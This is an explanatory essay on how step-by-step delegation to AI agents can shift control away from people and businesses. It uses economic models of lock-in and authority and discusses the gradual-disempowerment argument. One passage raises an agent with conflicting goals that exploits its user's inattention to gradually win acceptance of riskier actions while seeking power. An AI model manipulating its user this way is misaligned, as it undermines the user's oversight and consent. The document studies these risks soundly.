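# How Step-by-Step Delegation Can Transfer Control to AI Intermediaries

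## What it means to hand over control step by step

People and organisations tend to hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) in stages. They may first let an AI system advise on a task, then let it do part of the task, and eventually let it run the whole thing. Engineers have long graded machines along these lines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A separate worry is that each step may be useful, yet together they may leave a person or firm with less say over its own affairs than it would have agreed to at the outset.

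Kulveit and colleagues (2025) set out the catastrophic version of this worry as "gradual disempowerment". As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, many small advances in AI use could leave humans unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no machine rebelled. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented the idea to a general audience as possibly the hardest such scenario to stop. Creators and sellers similarly joined online platforms one step at a time, for sound reasons, and some now say they cannot afford to leave.

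### A shop that delegates in four stages

Small firms already use AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software, such as by placing an order or sending a message. *AI Agents Give Main Street Businesses Big Business Muscle* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists customer service, inventory, scheduling and compliance among the jobs that agents do for firms too small to hire staff for them. *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* (Mukherjee, 2026) advises people who run a business alone on similar uses.

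Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop starts using an AI system to help with parts and customer emails. At first it only makes suggestions, such as listing the brake pads that are running low, and she places the order herself. She loses nothing by ignoring the list, and she still knows the suppliers and their prices because she deals with them every week.

Next, the system drafts the order and the replies to customers, and she edits and sends them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, so at this stage she still takes every irreversible step herself. But she now starts from the system's choice of supplier and quantity.

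Then the system acts with her approval. It fills the basket, picks the supplier and waits for a yes or no. She can refuse, but she sees only the option the system chose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with an agent compiling a report. A less autonomous version asks the user what the report's format should achieve, while a more autonomous one settles on a format and asks for confirmation.

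Finally she turns on auto-approval, which lets the agent order, pay and reply without asking her to confirm each action. She can read the log, change her standing instructions or switch the system off. She may also keep limits in place. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation from scoped delegation (only orders under £200, say) and conditional delegation (only when the price is in its usual range). In the most autonomous design that Feng and colleagues describe, the user cannot change even the standing instructions and can only read a log or use an emergency off-switch.

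Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user along this path: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The shop's owner moves from one stage to the next because each move saves her time; a better system does not by itself cause the move.

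### Delegation, intermediaries and control

Delegation means letting another party decide or act on one's behalf, and the delegator is the person or organisation that hands over the task. *Overlaying Governance* explains that in contract law, a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. In the shop, the obligee is the customer waiting for a reply. Tomašev and colleagues add that delegation involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into pieces.

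An AI intermediary is an AI system, together with the company that runs it, that stands between a person and what that person wants to learn, buy, make or do. The definition includes the company because it can change the system while the delegator's instructions stay the same. Chin and colleagues recount a complaint from a software team at the chipmaker AMD that, after an update to the AI coding tool it used, the same human effort involved 80 times as many requests to the model and produced worse results.

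Control is the practical ability to set the goal, observe what the delegate does, overrule it, and take the task back. The bicycle shop's owner keeps all four abilities while the system only makes suggestions. Under auto-approval, she still sets the goal, but she observes the system through a log she may not read, and overruling it often means fixing something afterward. Whether she can take the task back depends on facts outside the software, such as whether anyone in the shop still knows the suppliers.

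This is narrower than the definition that Chin and colleagues propose. For them, control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It requires the capacity to set and re-set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with changing surroundings, and subordinates whose goals fit one's own. A heater too weak for a blizzard, for example, lacks the third of these. On that view, a person can be in control without directing the AI system at all, provided that things reliably turn out as the person intends. The broad definition has the advantage of not treating every delegated detail as a loss of control. A shepherd controls the flock through a dog without steering each sheep, and a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", that keeping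 control of a large aim may require giving up control of smaller ones. But good results today do not show that the delegator could still get them if the intermediary changed its terms. Judging dependence requires knowing that, so the narrower definition emphasizes the ability to overrule the intermediary and take back what was delegated.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software agents use their online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition of delegation and warns that without it the arrangement starts to resemble a transfer of the account. But a delegator can have the right to take a task back and still find it hard to do so in practice. The difficulty is measured by the exit cost, which is everything the delegator would lose or pay by leaving an intermediary or resuming the task. Chin and colleagues give the example of the payments firm Klarna. In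 2024 it reported that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it shrank its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring, so its exit cost included recruiting people again.

### Formal and real authority

An owner who has the right to overrule an AI system at any moment may still decide very little. Economists have described a similar problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders elect a board, but the top executives may dominate it, and they may in turn rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

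Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals. Let the shop's owner be the principal and the AI system the agent. Some of the available projects are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. By studying them, at a cost *g*(*E*), the owner learns what each is worth with probability *E*. The agent learns with probability *e*. If the owner is informed, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two parties' interests coincide. She accepts, because that beats both guessing and doing nothing. Her expected payoff is

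*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

and the agent holds real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although its formal authority is zero throughout.

She keeps studying until the benefit of a little more study equals the burden it adds, which happens when (1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*). The left side shrinks as *e* or *α* grows, so a more capable agent, or one whose interests are closer to hers, gives her less reason to study.

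As an invented example, let *B* be 100 and *α* be 0.8, and let studying reduce the owner's payoff by 50*E*². If the AI system finds its favourite option half the time, the owner studies enough to be informed in 60% of cases, and the system effectively decides 20%. In the rest, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If a better system finds its favourite 90% of the time, she is informed in only 28% of cases and the system decides 65%, but her expected payoff rises from 58 to about 76. She is right to give up more than half of her real authority in moving to the better system. The example assumes that the system's ability doesn't depend on how much she interferes. In the original model, the subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, which strengthens the case for giving up control.

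Two further results from Aghion and Tirole fit AI agents closely. A principal with many subordinates or a short deadline checks less, which shifts real authority to the subordinates. And under what they call contingent delegation, which is almost exactly how auto-approval works, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards, at some loss to herself. She then overrules the agent only when its choice would hurt her more than reversing it would, and lets smaller losses stand. The same reasoning applies to leaving the arrangement altogether, so a delegator will put up with any disadvantage smaller than the loss from leaving.

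This account assumes that the principal chooses sensibly how much to check. Tomašev and colleagues describe a less careful way of handing over control, in which people develop a "zone of indifference", a range of decisions they accept without scrutiny, and may end up with only "nominal authority" over the work. Both accounts are plausible, and a log of approvals would look much the same under either.

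### A test for a cumulative transfer

A delegator can lose real authority and be glad of it, so the loss alone cannot be the complaint. A series of handovers amounts to a cumulative transfer of control, in the sense that should worry a delegator, if it meets three conditions:

1. Each step improves the delegator's position when judged alone.
2. Each step raises the exit cost.
3. The end state is one that the delegator would have refused as a single offer.

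If the steps did not benefit the delegator, error or pressure would explain the transfer of control. If withdrawing did not become harder along the way, the delegator could take control back. And if the delegator would have accepted the final arrangement at the start, the steps were only a slow way to reach a good agreement.

The owner's final position need not be better than her first, even if each step is an improvement when judged alone. At each step, she compares this month's time saved with this month's fee, but does not count how the step will affect her bargaining position next year. Once it is hard to go back, the intermediary can raise its price or serve her less well, and staying may still be her best choice.

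The condition about refusal is the weakest part of the test because nobody actually makes the single offer. A delegator might refuse it out of ignorance, or accept it later only because her tastes have changed to suit her situation. The fairest way to apply the condition is to imagine the delegator as she was at the start, but fully informed about the end state, including its benefits. People can still disagree about whether she would refuse, as some familiar cases show.

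**Satellite navigation** makes each journey easier, and Chin and colleagues count it among the tools that lighten a truck driver's physical and mental load. It probably also becomes harder to give up as drivers stop learning routes. But the driver chooses the destination, watches the route on a screen and can overrule the system at any junction. Most people would surely accept the whole package if offered it at once, so the test is not met. The result depends on whose control is in question, since a taxi driver who earned a living from knowing the streets might have refused.

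An owner hires a manager, who takes over the staff rota, then the suppliers, then prices and hiring. Real authority moves to the manager and becomes harder to take back, because knowledge of the business is increasingly held by one person. Aghion and Tirole mention the golden parachute, a large payment to a departing executive, as one example of the cost of regaining authority. But owners advertise for managers, so they already seek this end state as a single offer. The case meets the test only if it ends in an arrangement the owner would never have advertised for, such as a manager she cannot dismiss because the customers would leave too.

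**An index fund** buys the shares on a published list and casts the votes that come with them. For a single saver, this case clearly fails the test, because the votes go to the fund with the first purchase rather than through a series of handovers, and one small holding would not have swayed a company anyway. Savers do not mind because, as Aghion and Tirole explain, when many co-owners share the return, each gains little from keeping watch and leaves it to the others. As a group, though, savers might well refuse to place a large share of all corporate votes with a few fund companies. A test applied to one delegator at a time cannot detect that, and the argument about society as a whole depends on such cases.

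### Neighbouring ideas

By this test, most delegation does not hand over control. That is the right result, because people can delegate a great deal of work and still be in charge of it. A delivery company that leaves driving to its drivers can replace a driver or change a route, and it would agree to the same arrangement again.

Losing a skill is also different from handing over control, although it can make it harder to leave an intermediary. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues point out that matches have made people better at lighting fires. Match makers gained no control over how people cook. Conversely, the bicycle shop's owner could still know how to write an invoice and yet be unable to leave, because the intermediary's system holds her records and her customers are used to dealing with her through it.

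Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, treats the two losses as parts of one process. He imagines people handing over decisions to an AI that is far more capable than they are and acts in their best interests, until society no longer trusts human decisions. The result would resemble a conservatorship, in which a legal guardian decides for someone who cannot. He holds that no reward could compensate for this, but someone who rejected that value judgment might accept the single offer. The scenario does show that control can pass to an AI that is neither hostile nor badly designed.

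In a cumulative transfer of control, the delegator consents to every step, which distinguishes it from a seizure of power by an AI or by a person using one. The delegator can also lose control without anyone gaining it, as in the example Chin and colleagues give of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose objectives conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention and gradually persuade them to accept riskier actions. This case blurs the distinction between transfer and seizure, because the user would have agreed to every step while the agent was seeking power all along.

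## Economic models: how steps that each pay can leave a person worse off

A delegator can gain from every step and still end up in a position she would have refused at the start. Economists and sociologists described several ways this can happen long before anyone had an AI agent. Depending on the model, the harm comes from the combined effect of many people's choices, a self-reinforcing early lead, a seller that raises its price once customers cannot easily leave, or dependence alone.

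### Small decisions and a lost railway

In the 1950s, a slow and uncomfortable passenger railway was the only way into Ithaca, New York, that worked in all weather. When conditions allowed, many people drove, flew or took the bus. The line earned too little and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. The closure gave Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, the idea he called the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay. He argued that if a hundred consumers each choose option x, their choices may together lead to a large outcome X that the same hundred would have voted against.

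No single car journey made a noticeable difference to the railway's survival, so it is hard to say what any traveller did wrong. But people also valued knowing that they could take the train when the roads were bad, and they had no way to pay for that, because a ticket paid only for a journey. Kahn proposed asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing the answer with what he actually spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the line costs $12,000 a year to run, and that a thousand residents each spend $10 a year on tickets but would have pledged $15. The railway takes in $10,000 and closes, although it was worth $15,000 to them. If they had been willing to pledge only $11 each, the total would not have covered the running cost, and closing the line would have been right, however much they regretted it.

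Travellers could not have saved the line just by foreseeing its closure. Each of them would still have had good reason to drive on a sunny day, because the railway's decision depended on everyone else's journeys.

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop moves customer emails from a part-time assistant to an AI system, a few at a time, until too little work remains to justify the assistant's wages. The shop then loses the person who could have taken the job back. The owner could have added up these decisions in advance because she made them all herself. She could not have done so if a wholesaler had closed its order line because hundreds of shops had stopped phoning it.

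### Early choices that fix later ones

Ithaca's railway disappeared because too few people used it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, keeping left becomes safer, and soon everyone does it.

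In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. There are two equally common types of adopter, R and S, who arrive in random order. When *m* people have already chosen A and *n* have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a* + *rm* | *b* + *rn* |
| S-type | *c* + *sm* | *d* + *sn* |

R-types start out preferring A (*a* > *b*) and S-types start out preferring B (*d* > *c*). Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value for R-types and *s* to its value for S-types. An S-type switches to A once A's lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*d* − *c*)/*s*, and an R-type switches to B once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Until then, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. The lead will eventually cross one of the thresholds, and from then on both types choose the leading technology, so its lead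 keeps growing. If each earlier adopter adds 1 and each type prefers its favourite by 5, a lead of six is permanent, and at the start the two technologies are equally likely to win.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose instead that everyone has the same preferences, and values A at 10 plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it, and B at 8 plus 2 for each person who has already adopted it. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 8. The second chooses A because it is now worth 11 and B is still worth 8, and later people choose A by a growing margin. After twenty people have chosen A, it is worth 30 to the next person, but B would have been worth 48 if those twenty had chosen B. A subsidy for B of just over 2 would have changed the first person's choice, but the twenty-first person would need a subsidy of more than 22. Arthur concludes that small taxes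 and subsidies have little effect once a market has locked in.

Arthur assumes that people choose once, cannot wait, know the current payoffs and care only about past adoptions. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody sets a price. The result depends on increasing returns. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites are used up, the two technologies share the market. They can also share it if the gains from adoption level off. Arthur found in 1989 that lock-in can get worse when people have rational expectations about one another's choices.

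The same reasoning applies to a single delegator if her own past use takes the place of the earlier adopters. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models this for a firm that builds on one developer's AI model in a first period and can switch to a new entrant's in the next. Early use gives the firm know-how that works only with the first model, which creates "learning-based lock-in" even though nobody charges for switching. If the first developer is open about its model, the firm may use it more early on and build up more of that know-how, but the entrant's model also becomes cheaper to adapt.

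Losing skill can have a similar effect. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people whose skill grows when they practise and decays when they delegate, and who delegate more when the AI system performs better than they do. Two people who start with nearly the same skill can end up with very different skill levels. The paper proves that, in this model, AI assistance can raise a person's performance at first and later leave it below what they would have achieved without AI, even though no seller takes advantage of them.

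### Bargains first, higher prices later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys models in which firms profit from lock-in. A customer faces a switching cost when she would have to repeat, with a new seller, an investment she has already made with the current one, such as buying equipment, learning a product or setting up an account. Switching costs can also come from loyalty schemes, which create them by contract, or from people growing fond of what they have chosen before. Exit cost is broader because it also includes the cost to a delegator of resuming the task herself.

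Switching costs can be large even for trivial goods. One study in the survey put the average cost of changing breakfast cereal brands at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Another estimated the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4% of a customer's loan. Farrell and Klemperer caution that these studies assume that customers ignore the future.

Their simplest model has two firms, two periods and one customer, and neither firm can commit to a future price. Suppose providing the service costs either firm 10 per period, and switching costs the customer 4. In period two, the firm that already serves her can charge just under 14, because its rival will not go below 10 and switching would cost her 4. Both firms foresee this extra profit and compete for it in period one, which drives the first price down to 6. She pays 20 in all, the same as if switching were free. More generally, if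 the service costs *c*₁ in period one and *c*₂ in period two, and switching costs *s*, the prices are *c*₁ − *s* and then *c*₂ + *s*, so the total is *c*₁ + *c*₂ whatever the value of *s*.

Whether the customer looks ahead makes no difference here, because the firms look ahead. A low first price followed by a high one, which Farrell and Klemperer call a bargain followed by a ripoff, therefore does not prove that anyone has lost money.

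Farrell and Klemperer warn that the simplest models are misleading and that outcomes are usually worse than in those models. A very low opening price may attract people who take the offer and leave, so firms don't give away all their later profits in advance. They may also spend those profits on advertising. If a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, a large customer base gives it a reason to keep that price high, and its rivals can then charge more too. Customers who expect a price cut to be temporary respond less to it, which weakens competition further. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance, but can lower prices if buyers believe that any price cut will last.

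### Power as the other side of dependence

A stronger party can demand things other than money. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed a theory general enough to cover children, lenders and nations. A depends on B more when A cares more about goals that B helps to achieve, and less when A can achieve them elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson's central premise is that the two quantities are equal:

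power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson gives no formula for combining the two sources of dependence and leaves that question to observation. But his theory has consequences that a price model can miss. Suppose two children have only each other to play with, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child left out wants to play as much as before, but the other now needs that child less and slowly comes to dominate. In the same way, the bicycle shop's owner could lose influence over an intermediary just because the intermediary gained other customers. Cutolo and Kenney (2021), in *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, apply the theory to businesses that rely on online platforms, from app developers to Amazon sellers. They argue that the benefits platforms use to attract these businesses also deepen the imbalance of power.

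In Emerson's theory, power is a potential, so an intermediary can have a great deal of it without ever raising its price. The theory therefore fits a concern about control better than the price models do.

Emerson also describes how the weaker party might restore the balance. It can care less about the goal, find other sources, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join forces with others in its position. For a delegator, finding other sources would include using several competing AI systems at once (multihoming). He distinguishes these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that the demands hurt less. If the owner decides that choosing suppliers never mattered to her, she will mind the system's choices less but depend on it just as much.

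### A worked example

Suppose the owner can hand over up to five tasks to an AI intermediary, one at a time. Each task is worth 10 to her in period one, and leaving after *k* steps would cost her 3*k*². In period two the intermediary provides the same benefit again but sets a new charge of 10*k* + 3*k*², which is the whole benefit plus the exit cost. She then loses 3*k*² whether she stays or leaves, so she may as well stay. Over the two periods she ends up with 10*k* − 3*k*².

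| Steps taken | Gain in period one | Exit cost | Exit cost added by the last step | Two-period total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 21 | −8 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 27 | −25 |

An owner who looks ahead takes a step only if its gain of 10 exceeds the exit cost it adds, so she stops after two steps. If she counted only the immediate gain, she would take all five and end up 25 worse off than if she had taken none.

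Ending at four or five steps meets all three conditions for a cumulative transfer of control: each step was a gain when judged alone, the exit cost rose every time, and she would have refused the final arrangement as a single offer. Ending at three fails the last condition because, although she has gone one step too far, she is still 3 ahead and would have accepted the package over nothing.

Emerson's measure of the intermediary's power over her is the largest charge she would accept before leaving. After five steps that is 125, made up of the benefit of 50 and the exit cost of 75. If the intermediary never charged her anything, she would be 100 better off over the two periods, but its power over her would still be 125.

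In the example, exit costs rise faster with each step, so the early steps benefit the owner and the later ones harm her. This pattern is plausible where tasks are connected. Two tasks have one link between them and five have ten, and someone who takes over the ordering may also need the stock records and customer emails. But real exit costs might rise more evenly. If each step added 3, it would leave her 7 better off, and she could safely take them all. If each added 12, even the first would be a mistake, though a short-sighted owner would still take it.

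### Rivals, contracts and foresight

The intermediary in the example faces no competition in period two. Suppose instead that a rival then offers an equally good service for free, and that moving to it costs the owner the same 3*k*². The first intermediary can then charge no more than this exit cost, because she would leave if it charged more. Her totals for one to five steps become 17, 28, 33, 32 and 25. She would still do best to stop at three, but even a short-sighted owner who takes all five comes out ahead. If there were more tasks to hand over, her total would first become negative at the seventh step.

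Rivals can remove the harm without removing the lock-in, if customers could use them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) raises the question of whether people who use a single AI assistant do so because it is better or because they are stuck. It counts the tasks people send to more than one assistant, because having tried a rival once is weak evidence that a person could rely on it.

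Business users have more to move when they switch AI providers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what ties them to American AI coding agents, including access permissions, links to other software, and collections of prompts and tests that fit one model's behaviour. It cites an estimate that shifting use to open models, which anyone can download and run, would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. This figure overstates lock-in, because some of the extra money users pay for closed models buys reliability and integration that they want. The paper also notes that users would switch despite these ties if the gap in price and performance were large enough.

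Competition in period one could protect the owner even better. If intermediaries knew that five steps would later let them charge 75, they would compete for her business until they had offered her all 75 in advance, and she would end up with the full 100, as in Farrell and Klemperer's simple model. But an AI company would then have to provide the service free and pay her 75 for signing up, and such offers attract people who take the money and leave. Intermediaries are therefore least likely to compensate owners fully in advance where exit costs are largest.

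A long-term contract avoids the problem by fixing the later charge before the exit cost exists. Without one, the careful owner stops at two tasks and gets 8, while the intermediary gets 32. If the intermediary promised to charge no more than 60 in period two, she could hand over all five tasks and end with 40, while the intermediary would get 60. Both would gain, so the intermediary has a reason to offer the contract to a careful customer, but not to a short-sighted one, from whom it can collect 125 without a contract.

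But quality is hard to specify in a contract. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm can exploit locked-in customers with poor service as easily as with high prices, and that fixing the price does little good if the parties cannot specify the quality. An intermediary could keep its price promise and still move the owner to a cheaper, less capable model.

The fear of being exploited later also does harm, because it keeps people from taking useful steps. *Delegation Rights* models this for people whose software agents work inside accounts on someone else's platform. If the platform can block the agents at any time, users and agent makers expect to lose part of the return on what they build, so they build too little. Giving users an unconditional right to delegate creates the opposite problem, since agents may then be used without regard for the privacy, safety and congestion problems they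 cause others. The paper's compromise protects only agents that meet verifiable requirements.

Foresight helps the owner in the worked example because she knows how fast the exit cost grows. If she saw the first step add 3 and assumed that every later step would too, she would expect an exit cost of 15 after five steps and take all five, but the actual exit cost would be 75. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that foresight is enough. Its main model assumes that users ignore the long-run effect of AI on their skills, and it shows that a more proficient AI system can then lower their productivity in the long run. The same paradoxes appear when users do look ahead.

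### When leaving gets cheaper

Better technology could make it easier for the delegator to leave an intermediary, even after she has taken all her steps. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to carry out a whole migration, including matching records between the two systems and testing the new connections. On this view, lock-in will vanish where the work of moving is the only obstacle. Agents could also keep a user active on several platforms at once, so she would not have to choose between staying and leaving.

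In the worked example, the owner who has taken five steps ends up better off if such a change brings the exit cost from 75 to below 50, a reduction of more than a third, before the intermediary sets its new charge. A reduction of that size seems quite achievable if most of the exit cost is the work of copying records and reconnecting software.

Even in the optimistic account, users who want to switch still face two obstacles: information they cannot export and other people who refuse to move. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes the first obstacle for personal assistants. Someone who leaves an assistant after several years loses its memory of her and has to teach a new one her preferences. If she has told it about her worries and relationships, part of the loss is psychological. The paper proposes that strong rights to transfer this history between providers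 would weaken the effect. But an intermediary that profits from the difficulty of leaving has little reason to offer such transfers voluntarily, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible too often.

### An intermediary that decides badly

In the worked example, the owner loses mainly because the intermediary can set its terms after the exit cost has built up, without having paid her for that advantage beforehand. Her short-sightedness only determines how many steps she takes. If the intermediary could not raise its charge, she would take all five steps and finish 100 better off, whether or not she looked ahead.

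In these models, the danger comes from price, or from quality that a firm cuts to save money. They leave out an intermediary that seeks no profit and simply decides badly. Suppose a charity provides the shop's system for free, and after an update the system starts ordering the wrong parts, which costs the owner 60 in period two. Leaving would cost her 75, so she stays. A profit-seeking intermediary would try to keep her losses below 75 so that she did not leave, but a malfunctioning one has no such limit, and her losses may be well past 75 before she notices them. A promise about price would not protect her. Rivals would help only if she could recognise the bad decisions and the other systems did not make the same ones.

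*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses this case by weighing an AI system's competence against the difference between its values and the delegator's. Delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even when the values differ moderately, if the system's better knowledge or wider reach makes up for the difference, but delegating everything requires values that match almost perfectly. The owner could therefore be right to let a system order brake pads but wrong to let it run the shop, even if it charged her nothing and she could stop using it at any time.

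## The argument that society as a whole could lose control this way

The travellers who drove to Ithaca caused a railway to close, though none of them had decided to close it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states in a similar way, and that the loss could be permanent and could even end in human extinction.

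### The six claims

The argument consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
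4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if several systems drift far enough, especially together, humans will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

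### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate acts explicit control. Besides voting and shopping, these include strikes, boycotts, donations and refusing to work in an industry. Implicit control happens without anyone intending it. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays for her work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Human workers and shoppers therefore shape most of what the economy produces.

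States depend on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that impoverishes its citizens reduces its own tax revenue, and its police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves would not have that limit.

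In this account, implicit control is the more important of the two. It is also easier to overlook, because nobody has seen a modern society without it. The nearest example is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its people, so it can take less notice of them.

### Why people would keep delegating

A firm in a competitive market may have less choice about delegating than the owner of the bicycle shop. If its rivals let AI systems pick suppliers and investments within seconds, and it insists that a manager review each decision, it may lose too much business to survive. Each handover then benefits the firm only by keeping it from falling behind, and all the firms might have preferred that none of them had started. States face similar pressure from rival states.

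Firms may also choose AI systems over staff even when the systems are no better at the work. A developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI.

Expecting AI to take over a job can do damage before it happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a human skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who expects AI to do all bookkeeping in five years has little reason to spend three years learning it, and firms have little reason to train her. Bookkeepers become scarce, which gives firms another reason to automate. If the AI system then turns out to be mediocre, there may be too few bookkeepers left to replace it, making it harder for society to stop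 relying on AI even though the forecast was wrong.

### Growing richer while losing influence

People could lose influence while their lives improve. In relative disempowerment, they keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

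Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Working households receive all the wages and own a quarter of the capital, so their income is 70. AI then raises output to 1,000 and wages fall to zero. These households now receive 250, more than three times as much as before, but their share of total income has fallen from 70% to 25%. If output had only doubled to 200, they would have received 50, which is less than their original income.

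Humans still receive all the income in this example, although it has moved from some humans to others. For humanity as a whole to lose economic influence, AI systems would have to own wealth themselves, or spend people's wealth in ways those people do not want.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that societies broadly serve people is easy to accept because it is modest. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and that markets have supported human trafficking, but their argument requires only that things could be far worse.

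The argument may overstate how much people's political power depends on their labour. Norway became rich on oil and remained a democracy, and many countries pay pensions to people who no longer work and will never fight in a war. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners vote, and that Norwegians built their institutions when the state still depended on their work. But that suggests political rights can outlive the economic need that helped produce them, possibly for a long time.

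Much therefore depends on whether both kinds of control weaken when the systems need people less. Implicit control does, almost by definition. This is less obvious for explicit control, since a law that gives every adult a vote applies regardless of wages. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to think explicit control would weaken too. Politicians who rely on AI systems to advise on laws, draft them and interpret them may keep only formal authority. And a state that no longer depends on taxes from its citizens risks less by ignoring them.

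Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum was worth doing. AI systems can increasingly do both. In a simplified path the paper sketches, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. On that path, rising wages in the early years would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

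The claim that AI will serve harmful incentives more effectively points towards harm only if those who profit from harm adopt AI faster than their opponents or can spend more on it. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes, and AI would presumably have made its campaign more effective, but it would also have helped the doctors and regulators on the other side. Assuming that the harmful side has an advantage in speed or spending is plausible when a large company faces a small public agency, but the argument has to make that assumption separately.

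Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments can also spread trouble, because they carry any influence, good or bad. By the same reasoning, the links can correct problems, as when governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco. A stronger argument against relying on them is that using one system to repair another can shift the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them. By Emerson's account of power, the state has gained power over them even if it is generous.

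### Would well-advised owners let this happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its writer calls very rough notes, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Human workers may stop earning, but AI systems will have human owners. If the systems receive no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they do, competition among systems that are cheap to copy may push wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. People would also remain the main buyers of culture, so they would still influence what AI systems produced.

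The critic also doubts that the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems reliably do what these people want, each of them can have a truthful and extremely capable adviser. The adviser would warn them if they were about to lose everything by competing, which would give them a reason to stop. The critic guesses that all humans losing control despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

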